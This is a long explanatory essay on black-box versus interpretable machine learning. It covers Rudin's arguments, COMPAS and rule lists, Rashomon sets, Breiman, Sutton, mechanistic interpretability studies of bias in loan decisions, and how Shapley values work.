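# Will machine learning stay a black box? The future of opaque models and of interpretability research

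## What counts as a black box, and what it would mean for black boxes to dominate

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. Programmers choose a general kind of formula, and a training algorithm adjusts the numbers in it until its outputs fit the examples. The finished formula is called a model. Lenders use models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, judges consult them on bail and parole, and millions of people use them to write text. Some models are simple enough to work through by hand. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it contains billions of numbers or because a company keeps it secret. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for at least 25 years over whether accurate prediction requires such models. The argument matters in practice because a borrower who is refused a loan may want to know why, and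 an engineer who sees a wrong output needs to find the fault.

Much depends on the kind of data. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is an input variable, which is one item of data that goes into a model, such as age or income. These variables have plain meanings, unlike pixels or raw text. The brightness of one pixel in a photograph means very little until a model combines it with neighbouring pixels, and neural networks do this best.

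A neural network consists of arithmetic units arranged in layers, and a deep network has many layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on the training examples. Each step is easy arithmetic, but the network is hard to understand because its output depends on all the steps together and nobody chose any weight to stand for anything. A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and people then use for many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another.

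### Two senses of "black box"

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines a black box as any system that hides its internal logic from the user. This definition combines two cases that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin separates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For Rudin, a black box is either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps private.

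American courts have widely used a score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. Its owner, Northpointe, treats the formula as a trade secret, but the formula is probably not complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard learning algorithm, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company released it. Her evidence is indirect because outsiders can't see the formula.

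Google's language model Gemma-3 is the reverse case, because anyone can download all its weights but it is still hard to understand. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England used the 12-billion-weight version to decide invented mortgage applications. They tried to tie the model's internal handling of race to identifiable parts, but could not.

Publishing COMPAS would open it to inspection, but Google has already published Gemma-3, so that model needs a different remedy. Rudin points out that outsiders at least know the form and input variables of a complicated public model, but may not even be able to run test cases through a secret one. She adds that the owner of a secret model has a commercial reason to make it complicated, because competitors can easily reverse-engineer a very simple one. Some models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's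 Claude, are black boxes in both senses. They run on very large networks, and Cook and Kazinnik (2025) note in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* that the companies do not release the weights and that users reach the models only by sending data over the internet.

### One loan refusal, three kinds of account

A lender using a model might turn down an applicant who has recently missed a payment and whose credit record shows a high percentage of delinquent accounts.

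Suppose first that the lender uses an interpretable model, one whose designers have constrained its form so that a person can follow how it reaches its outputs. In Rudin's example, the model denies a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or at least four bad past accounts, or at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. Our applicant was refused solely because she meets the last condition. Even if the model had hundreds of such conditions, the lender would need to show her only one that she meets. Guidotti and colleagues would call this local interpretability, because she can understand the decision in her own case; global interpretability means that a person can follow how the model reaches every possible outcome. They count decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable kinds. Another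 is the generalized additive model, which adds up one separately plotted curve per input variable, sometimes with a few pairwise terms. No definition of interpretability suits all purposes, though, and Rudin insists that what counts as interpretable varies with the field.

Now suppose the lender uses a large neural network on the same table of data. It can still offer her a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for a black box's output. One popular form is the counterfactual, such as that she would have qualified if she had owed $5,000 less and saved 50% more. It might be equally true that a job paying $500 more a week would have been enough. These counterfactuals give her goals without describing how the network calculated her score from her record, and the lender cannot know which change she would find easier. Other methods divide the score among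 the input variables (Shapley values are the usual example) or fit a simpler model to the black box's outputs.

The worry with accounts of this kind is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A simple stand-in that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. It can also agree for the wrong reasons. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a stand-in that uses race could imitate the model's predictions fairly well. A reader would then wrongly conclude that the original model used race.

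The remaining approach is mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a trained network's internal representations and computations to explain how they produce its behaviour. They look for features, which are internal patterns that stand for some concept, and for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Tripathy and Buckmann studied a case similar to our lender's, but with a language model making the decisions. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one name was typically Black and the other typically White, and had Gemma-3 approve or deny each application. The approval rates were almost equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. They then measured the average difference between the two groups in the network's internal activity at the point of decision, layer by layer. The difference grew from near zero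 to about 1,200 (in the network's own units) in the second-to-last layer and fell to about 8 in the last.

To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they added multiples of it to the activity for 32 approved applications with White names. In the middle layers, the largest multiple turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Shifting the activity in the opposite direction for refused applicants with Black names had far less effect. They then searched for the source with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to re-express another network's activity as a few active features at a time, and found no feature for race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoder may have been too small to isolate it.

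The experiment would be of little help to an applicant. It located information inside the network that could change a decision and that approval rates alone had not revealed. But the strongest intervention was forty times the natural difference, so the result is better evidence of what the network can be made to do than of what it does with an ordinary application. The draft is also preliminary. Partial knowledge of a model's internals can still be useful. Cook and Kazinnik, who did find racial gaps in the loan decisions of several older open models, reduced those gaps by a third on average by adjusting internal activity, without fully explaining the decisions.

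Many language models already write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is easy to read and looks like an explanation, but it may not be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

### How the question arose

The dispute took its modern shape in 2001. The Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant, predicting such things as the next day's ozone level and whether a chemical compound contained chlorine, and when he returned to university he was dismayed by what his colleagues published. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) opens by describing nature as a black box that takes in causes and gives out effects, and divides statisticians into two cultures. Members of the data-modelling culture assume that a fairly simple random process generated the data, estimate its parameters and draw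 conclusions from them. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second. In a published comment, Brad Efron of Stanford thought 2% was far too low for the statisticians around him.

Breiman thought accuracy and simplicity conflict, and he called this the Occam dilemma, after the old advice to prefer the simpler account. His evidence came largely from decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. He gave a single tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave a random forest, in which perhaps a hundred varied trees vote on each case, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Replacing a single tree with a forest cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on a set of printed letters, but only from 25.3%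 to 24.2% on diabetes data. He advised pursuing accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

Two of the replies printed with Breiman's paper anticipate much of the later argument. David Cox objected that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in their data, such as how cutting medical X-rays by a tenth would affect cancer rates, and that such predictions are shaky without some understanding of the underlying process. Bruce Hoadley worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, which had sold scorecards since the 1960s. These were in effect generalized additive models, and the firm sometimes had to wait for lawyers and regulators to approve them. Hoadley reported that his large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on one of the firm's data sets. He was describing his employer's product and did not claim that the result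 would hold everywhere.

Breiman's view has held up on images, speech and text. A neural network designed for handwritten postal codes already had a lower error rate than his forest, 5.1% against 6.2%, and deep networks later came to dominate such problems. His view is more contested for tabular data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the dilemma is not generally real, and that Breiman saw one because by "simple" he meant linear models and trees that the computers of the time could not optimise. She relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given class that predict nearly as well as the best one. She also separates problems by noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, but two people with identical records may differ in whether they repay a loan. She says complex networks have gained almost nothing on noisy problems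 like the second. Breiman's figures for letters and diabetes fit this distinction, but his breast-cancer figures fit it less well, because the forest halved the error there.

### Four meanings of "dominate"

A prediction that black boxes will dominate could refer to the share of models that people build, the share of decisions that models make, the share of high-stakes decisions (such as those on bail, credit or medical treatment), or the most capable systems. Black boxes can dominate by some of these measures and not by others. For example, a bank might use forty readable scorecards to decide 2,000 loan applications a day and one large language model to sort 200,000 customer messages. The scorecards are interpretable, and they make up about 98% of the bank's models and make all the high-stakes decisions. The language model is a black box, but it makes about 99% of all decisions and is the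 bank's most capable system.

Something like this split exists in real lending. The strongest general-purpose systems are deep networks that nobody can follow step by step, so black boxes already dominate in capability. Yet Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that handing loan decisions directly to a language model is not standard practice, and Tripathy and Buckmann add that language models usually predict less well than established models on tabular data. Language models could therefore be the most capable systems of 2035 without deciding most loans. Interpretable models would not necessarily decide them instead, because the established methods include forests and other large collections of decision trees, which are also black boxes.

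Hybrid systems are harder to count. Several studies that Tripathy and Buckmann cite propose using a language model to extract information from text and a conventional model to use that information in the credit decision. If the conventional model is a scorecard, a person can follow how it adds up the score but not how the language model produced one of the inputs. The count also depends on whether secrecy qualifies. COMPAS, which some courts rely on, is a black box if proprietary ownership is enough to make it one, but probably not if only complexity counts. Anyone who forecasts the future of black boxes therefore has to specify which sense of the term they mean, as well as which share.

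There are four broad positions on what should happen. Some researchers would replace black boxes with interpretable models wherever the stakes are high. Others would accept black boxes and judge them by testing how they behave. Many who work on mechanistic interpretability hope to interpret large networks after training, and a smaller group would rather build large models that are interpretable from the start. They also disagree about the facts: whether interpretable models predict less well, and on what data; whether anyone can rely on an explanation of a large network; whether the law and the ordinary pressures of deployment favour opaque systems or interpretable ones; and how much interpretability research could achieve by the mid-2030s.

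## The case for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions

Some researchers want people to stop using black boxes for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, at least where an interpretable model predicts as well. Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, the best known of them, argues that no explanation of a black box can be fully faithful to it, that anyone who relies on such an explanation has to trust two models instead of one, and that an interpretable model usually predicts just as well. Her case depends mostly on the last claim, because if black boxes predicted strokes much better than interpretable models, a hospital might reasonably accept a poor explanation in return for fewer deaths.

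### Two models to trust instead of one

If an explanation faithfully reproduced everything a black box computes, in a form people could follow, it would itself be an interpretable model and, as Rudin points out, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that people use alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere, and they usually can't tell where.

This is a strong argument against stand-in models that imitate a black box's outputs. It is weaker against explanations that are merely incomplete, since they can leave things out and still be accurate. But Rudin thinks incomplete explanations can be useless too. Her example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's answer. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Someone who sees only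 the husky map learns which part of the picture mattered, but not why the network preferred the dog to the flute. Rudin would rather call most of these methods "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

The problem has already caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, so a linear model of it could depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Neither side can settle the matter while the COMPAS formula remains secret.

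An explanation also makes mistakes harder to trace, because when a prediction looks wrong, the fault may lie in the black box, the explanation or both. Judges who use COMPAS also have to allow for the seriousness of the current charge themselves, because the score doesn't include it. They can't know how far to adjust the score without seeing what went into it, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the seriousness of the charge is left out.

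### COMPAS against three rules

A much simpler model seems to predict as well as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS (short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) produced it from records in Broward County, Florida, and it predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years. This is the whole model:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
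3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

These rules predict no arrest for a 30-year-old woman with one prior offence, but they predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record. Many people would find the second prediction unjust, but the man's lawyer can see exactly which rule to challenge.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions, false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data. This result comes from only one county, and some other model might predict better than both. COMPAS is also a black box mainly because it is secret, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of secrecy than about the value of complexity. Rudin relies on other studies for evidence about complexity. They found that standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones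 predict reoffending about equally well across many types of crime and definitions of reoffending.

A long questionnaire also leaves more room for typing errors. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS and supposes that people mistype 1% of them. At that rate, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99^130), though Rudin says only that more than half would. The three-rule list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so about 3% of its forms would contain an error. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, and many errors would not change the decision. It also depends on Rudin's count of the factors. If only 20 entries affected the score for rearrest, 18% of forms would contain an error in at least one of them.

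### How CORELS chooses its rules

CORELS searches for the rule list that has the lowest total of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in a list. When λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best three-rule list misclassifies 34% of the training cases and the best ten-rule list misclassifies 30%. The short list scores 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and the long one scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, so CORELS would choose the short list even though it makes more errors. If the analyst set λ below about 0.006, CORELS would choose the ten-rule list. "Optimal" therefore means that no other rule list has a lower total score on the training data for the λ the analyst chose.

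Finding the best list is hard because the number of possible lists is enormous. Rudin says checking them all might take a modern laptop until the end of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. Older algorithms avoided this by adding one condition at a time and never reconsidering the whole list. They could end up with 200 conditions where five would have been as accurate. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out large groups of lists at once, and solved the Broward County problem in under a minute.

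The same approach can produce scoring systems, in which a person adds up a few whole-number points and looks up the total in a table. The RiskSLIM algorithm produced a five-line system for predicting arrest within three years of release. Someone aged 40 or over with no prior arrests scores −1, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%, while a score of 4 corresponds to 95.3%. Doctors have designed such scores by hand for decades. Rudin's statement to US senators, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, describes a score that her laboratory made with neurologists to predict seizures in critically ill patients. She calls it the only AI model in use for monitoring the brain in critical care, and says doctors could adopt it only because they understand it.

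### The New York manholes

Rudin came to these views through a project, begun in 2007, with the power company Con Edison to predict fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records from the 1880s. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls starting with a black box that led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. According to her 2025 paper on Breiman, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression, which adds up weighted input variables and turns the total into a probability.

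On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But the engineers could read the simple models, which helped them spot errors in the data and false assumptions in the team's approach. Correcting these improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had. The advantage of the simple models was that they led the team to these corrections. They were not necessarily more accurate, since the corrected data would presumably have helped a black box too.

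It is still surprising that such different algorithms performed almost equally well. Rudin and her colleagues have spent several years on a mathematical explanation.

### Why a large set of good models tends to contain simple ones

The explanation starts from the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as follows. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f on the training data, and let f̂ be the model in F with the lowest error. For a chosen tolerance θ (theta), the Rashomon set is

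R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }.

If the best tree misclassifies 30% of cases and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies at most 31%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

One version of the argument is probabilistic. Suppose a class contains 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and somebody draws a smaller class from it at random. Semenova and colleagues calculate that a draw of 526 models has at least a 99% chance of including a good one. If only 0.1% of the models were good, the draw would need to contain 5,156 models for the same guarantee.

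Nobody picks simple models at random, so their main theorem relies on closeness instead. Each model is treated as a point, with models that give similar outputs close together. The theorem assumes that every complicated model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ (delta). If we pack as many balls of radius δ as possible inside the set without overlap, each ball is centred on a complicated model and so must contain a simple one. Because the balls don't overlap, these simple models are all different. A set with room for four balls therefore contains at least four accurate simple models, and a larger set has room for more.

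The theorem mainly assumes that simple models are spread throughout the complicated class and that a small change in a model's outputs never causes a large jump in its error. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the first assumption reasonable because small decision trees can approximate larger ones. They also cite a theorem that a single, deeper tree can reproduce any boosted collection of trees (one in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it). That is less reassuring, since a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to follow than the collection. In these theorems, "simple" means only that the models come from a smaller or less flexible class, so a person may not be able to read them.

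Semenova and colleagues concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest a rough test. If several very different algorithms trained on the same dataset perform about equally well on new cases, the Rashomon set is probably large and an interpretable model is probably worth looking for.

### How noise enlarges the set

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that so many real datasets have large Rashomon sets because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes. For example, whether a released prisoner reoffends may depend on whether he finds a job, which nobody can determine from his file on the day of release.

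The first is that noise makes a model's measured error more variable. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and each error counts as 1 and each correct prediction as 0, the variance is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the model is wrong on 26% of cases (8% that it still gets wrong and 18% that it used to get right), and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19.

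The second step is that higher variance makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new cases. Semenova and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the two. Its main term grows with the square root of the variance divided by the number of training cases, so in this example the noise would raise that term by nearly half.

At the third step, the analyst notices the gap when her complicated model does badly on held-out data, and she switches to a simpler class of models. The researchers imitated this procedure on four real datasets by adding noise and then using held-out data to choose the depth of a decision tree. As the noise increased, the best depth fell.

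The last step is that good models make up a larger share of a simpler class, because extra complexity adds some good models but many more bad ones. The researchers prove this for decision trees, assuming that every endpoint of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly and that the data include enough uninformative input variables. They also measured the pattern on 19 datasets. Because good models make up a larger share of the analyst's new class, the argument about balls suggests that an even simpler class may do as well.

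Noise also seems to enlarge the Rashomon set even when the analyst keeps the same model class. When the researchers randomly reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The two halves of the theory also don't fully fit together, because the argument about balls requires a smooth measure of error, while most of the results on noise count each prediction as right or wrong. The researchers don't yet know how to extend those results to some smoother measures.

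The amount of data also matters. The main term in their limit falls to a tenth when the number of training cases grows a hundredfold, so a lender with millions of records has less reason to give up a complicated model than a hospital with a few thousand. On a large dataset, noise still caps the accuracy any model can reach, but it gives simple models less of an advantage.

### When equally good models give different answers

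When the Rashomon set is large, two rule lists can be equally accurate overall and still make different predictions about the same defendant. An interpretable model lets him see which rule counted against him, but not why the court uses that list instead of one that would have favoured him. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a 2026 paper on this problem, points out that small changes in the training data or the learning procedure can produce the same arbitrariness. Black boxes have the problem too, though secrecy or complexity may hide it.

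Rudin treats the abundance of good models partly as an opportunity. She and her colleagues describe algorithms that find every good model in some simple classes. One algorithm produced the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data, and an expert can look through them for one that is fairer or fits common knowledge in the field better. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) tried to reduce disagreement among the good models. They correct cases whose recorded outcome none of the good models can predict, use held-out data to correct local biases, and adjust pairs of models whose predictions conflict for similar people. An analyst can then condense the reconciled predictions into a single interpretable model. In their experiments, disagreement fell and accuracy remained competitive, but someone still has to choose the reconciliation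 method.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin uses the theory to limit her claim to noisy problems, such as predicting reoffending, and to exclude problems in which the input determines the answer. In her 2025 paper, she puts computer vision and language processing in the non-noisy group and accepts that huge neural networks dominate both fields. She thinks noisy and non-noisy problems are so different that they amount to separate subfields.

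The distinction also helps explain why post-hoc explanations fall short. Rudin and colleagues note that a Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function generates the outcomes without noise. A trained black box is usually such a function, since the same input gives the same output every time. A simple model trained to imitate it may therefore lose accuracy, even if a simple model trained on the real, noisy outcomes would not.

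The amount of noise in a problem does not perfectly predict whether simple models will do well on it. Handwritten digits have hardly any noise, yet almost any method classifies them well because the digits look so different from one another. In language, by contrast, the next word is often uncertain, but very large networks predict it far better than small models can, probably because they have so much text to learn from.

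Mammograms fall in between, because the input is an image but the outcome, whether a woman will develop cancer years later, is uncertain. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a professional society's report of a keynote that Rudin gave in April, describes her work on a black box that predicted this risk well. Her team discovered that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, and they built a much simpler model based on those differences. The simpler model performed nearly as well, a slightly weaker result than Rudin usually claims, but it also gave radiologists a warning sign they had not known about.

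### What Rudin excludes from the argument

Interpretable models need not be small. Rudin's laboratory has helped to build neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and the similarity scores actually determine the classification. Rudin reported in 2018 that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had derived them from, though harder to train.

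She has no interpretable replacement for large language models. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, an interview, she says that researchers don't even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT, and she compares their handling of information to blending it into a smoothie. She repeated the point to AIhub in August 2026 and called the problem an important direction for future work. Her case for replacement therefore can't simply extend to a language model that reads loan applications or medical notes. A lender could instead use an interpretable model on tabular data, but only if the table contains the information relevant to the decision.

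Rudin also expects black boxes to remain in use in other areas. She told AIhub that they are generally fine where mistakes matter little, as in advertising, and where a person can check the output, as when a model outlines organs on a medical scan and a human corrects the lines. In 2018 she said that some high-stakes task might require a complete black box, but that she had never come across one. Her experience is useful evidence because she has worked on many applications, though she has mostly chosen problems that suit her methods.

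### Why black boxes persist

Many organisations still buy black boxes, even if interpretable models do as well. Rudin's main explanation is profit, since a company that charges for each prediction would lose much of its income if customers could copy its model onto an index card. The company also loses nothing when its model is wrong, even if a mistake in a prisoner's score keeps him in prison for years longer. During the Californian wildfires of 2018, Google displayed air-quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter that rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities, when other models rated it dangerous and residents were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong because the model was secret.

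Sellers sometimes reply that secrecy prevents people from gaming a score. Rudin thinks a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that an applicant can raise her credit score only by becoming a better borrower. This is plausible for credit but much less so for fraud detection, where publishing the rules would mostly help people disguise fraud.

Interpretable models also take more computation and more help from domain experts, and many organisations employ nobody who knows how to build them. Rudin says university courses teach deep learning alongside decision-tree algorithms from the 1980s and 1990s, so few researchers know the modern interpretable methods. Many also never try to build an interpretable model because they believe it must be less accurate. As an example of this belief, Rudin cites a chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling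 as models become easier to explain. The chart has no numbers on its axes and is not based on any data.

In 2018 she called profit the major obstacle and saw no way around it except policy, but in the interview with Gulan she calls the belief in a trade-off the biggest barrier. These obstacles need different remedies, since better teaching could correct a mistaken belief but would not change what is profitable.

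### Two proposals for policy

Rudin's stronger proposal, from 2018, would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Sellers would have to make sure that no such model existed, and she suggests that selling a black box despite an equally good interpretable model could count as false advertising. To replace the lost licence fees, a government or charity could pay developers a lump sum and release the model to the public. She warns that the ban could discourage companies from useful work if governments applied it too broadly.

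Her weaker proposal would let organisations introduce a black box as long as they reported how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. Organisations would then have to try interpretable methods, and buyers could judge whether any extra accuracy from the black box was worth the loss of transparency.

Rudin has mostly argued for the stronger version since. In her statement to senators, she asked for it to cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with exceptions for models that are 100% accurate and for outputs that people can easily check. According to INFORMS, she said at the April 2026 keynote that nobody can justify choosing black boxes by default where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models do just as well.

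A regulator would first have to define "equally accurate" by choosing the tolerance θ in the definition of the Rashomon set. With a tolerance of zero, a black box that was more accurate by a tenth of a percentage point would escape the ban, even though that lead might disappear on next year's data. The regulator would also need to define "interpretable" for each field, because Rudin insists that no general definition exists. Companies would also have little incentive to search thoroughly for free competitors to their own products.

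The reporting duty has the same conflict of interest, but it would be easier to enforce. Once a company had published a figure for the best interpretable model it could find, academics and rival firms could try to beat it. They would need access to the company's data, which Rudin's proposal does not mention.

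## The case that black boxes will prevail and can be judged from outside

Many people who build machine-learning systems expect black boxes to prevail despite proposals like Rudin's. Some researchers argue that general methods with plenty of computation eventually beat anything designed around human knowledge. Others predict that tools for explaining any model will spread more easily than interpretable models. Several philosophers also hold that people may rely on a model they don't understand if it has done well in proper tests. The first two claims are forecasts, while the third is about what people should accept, so someone could expect black boxes to prevail and still regret it.

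### Computation against human knowledge

The claim about computation draws heavily on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by a founder of reinforcement learning, the field in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton describes four fields in which methods that relied on computation beat methods built on human knowledge. Most chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. In Go, search and learning from self-play succeeded 20 years later, after attempts to use human knowledge had failed. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained hand-coded knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

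Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher on a three-year project treats her computing budget as fixed, so the quickest way to improve her program is to add what she knows about the problem. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from someone who uses search or learning on a much larger scale.

Sutton thinks the world is too complex for researchers to build their concepts of it into a program, so programs should discover their own. His essay doesn't discuss interpretability, but it implies fairly directly that the most capable models will rely on patterns that nobody chose and that people may not recognise.

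This doesn't count against every interpretable model. CORELS, which found the three-rule list for predicting arrests, finds its rules by search, much as Sutton recommends, rather than taking them from experts. The analyst restricts only the form of the answer. That restriction limits what extra computation can achieve, because a faster computer can't improve on the best short list. But the limit matters less where data are scarce and noisy. A lender can't create millions of borrowers the way a Go program can play millions of games against itself, and none of Sutton's four fields resembles lending. He also picks cases in which general methods won, and he acknowledges that vision networks kept some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across a whole image.

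### Whether a very large network has a short description

Some sceptics doubt that anyone could describe the largest models both truthfully and briefly. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind has to fit into about a paragraph. That is less than a kilobyte, or less than a billionth of the size of the model. If a text that short could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

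Hendrycks and Hiscott think a summary that kept a model's main patterns and left out the exceptions would often omit the most dangerous behaviour. For example, an engineer might know that a car's vision system usually recognises pedestrians by their upright shape, and still be unable to predict what it will do when someone is pushing a bicycle. They also question whether a network reasons in steps a person could understand. Human decisions can be hard to explain too, and drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next.

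This argument is strong against a complete description of a model but weaker against a partial one. Even for a very large model, the question of whether it uses an applicant's race has a short answer. The size of the file may also exaggerate the model's complexity. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that part of the file is redundant. They still want researchers to look inside models, and recommend studying broad patterns of activity across many units, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They have a stake in this advice, since their article describes such work as their own.

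Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research accepts that explanation may never catch up with the complexity of models. He thinks this matters less than it seems, because a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong.

### Explanation tools that fit any model

The statistician Christoph Molnar expects people to combine black boxes with separate explanation tools. His forecast, *The Future of Interpretability*, is a chapter in an online textbook, and he calls it speculation. He starts from three premises:

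- Digitisation will turn all interesting information into data.
- People will automate any task that a machine can do more cheaply.
- Nobody can specify a goal perfectly. A company whose only goal is to earn money may poison a river unless a law forbids it.

Digitisation encourages automation, but automating a badly specified goal can do harm. Molnar thinks people will use interpretability tools to notice when the goal they specified differs from what they wanted. He has also met many people who avoid machine learning because they can't explain the models to others, so he expects better tools to increase its use.

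These premises show why people will want explanations. His separate argument for making them post-hoc is modularity. A tool that needs only a model's inputs and outputs works with any model. A bank could replace a random forest with a neural network and keep its explanation software, or keep the forest and change the software. With a scorecard, the bank can't change the explanation without changing the model. Separate tools are also easier to automate. Software could train many models, choose the most accurate and then produce a standard set of explanations. One might be permutation importance, which shuffles the values in one column of the data and measures how much the model's errors increase.

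Molnar concedes that interpretable models with good assumptions often predict better on small datasets. He expects datasets to keep growing, but that will do little for a hospital that studies a rare disease. The automated software could also include interpretable models among its candidates and choose one whenever it predicts as well as a black box. Most importantly, Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations still applies, because modularity makes an explanation tool convenient but doesn't make its explanations faithful to the model.

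### How Shapley values divide up a prediction

Shapley values have become the standard post-hoc explanation method for tabular data. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a model, the members are the input variables, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output.

Suppose a model outputs 10 with neither of its two input variables, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone and 20 with both. If we add A first, the output rises by 4, and adding B then raises it by 6. If we add B first, the output rises by 2, and adding A then raises it by 8. A variable's Shapley value is the average rise it produces over the two orders, so A receives (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 and B receives (6 + 2) / 2 = 4. The two values add up to the whole rise from 10 to 20.

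The general formula for input variable i, out of d variables, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here S is any set of the other variables, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's output when it is given only the variables in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly those in S come before i. Twenty input variables form more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of these sets. The best-known software is SHAP.

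The result tells a user how much of this prediction to credit to each variable, on average over the orders. It doesn't tell her how the variables work together. In the example, A alone adds 4 and B alone adds 2, but both together add 10. The remaining 4 comes from their combination, and the method gives half of it to each. A model without any such combination can produce the same explanation:

| | Model with a combined effect | Model without one |
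|---|---|---|
| Output with neither variable | 10 | 10 |
| Output with A alone | 14 | 16 |
| Output with B alone | 12 | 14 |
| Output with both | 20 | 20 |
| Shapley value of A | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of B | 4 | 4 |

A user who sees that B contributed 4 might expect the output to fall to 16 without B. It would in the model without a combined effect, but in the other model it would fall to 14.

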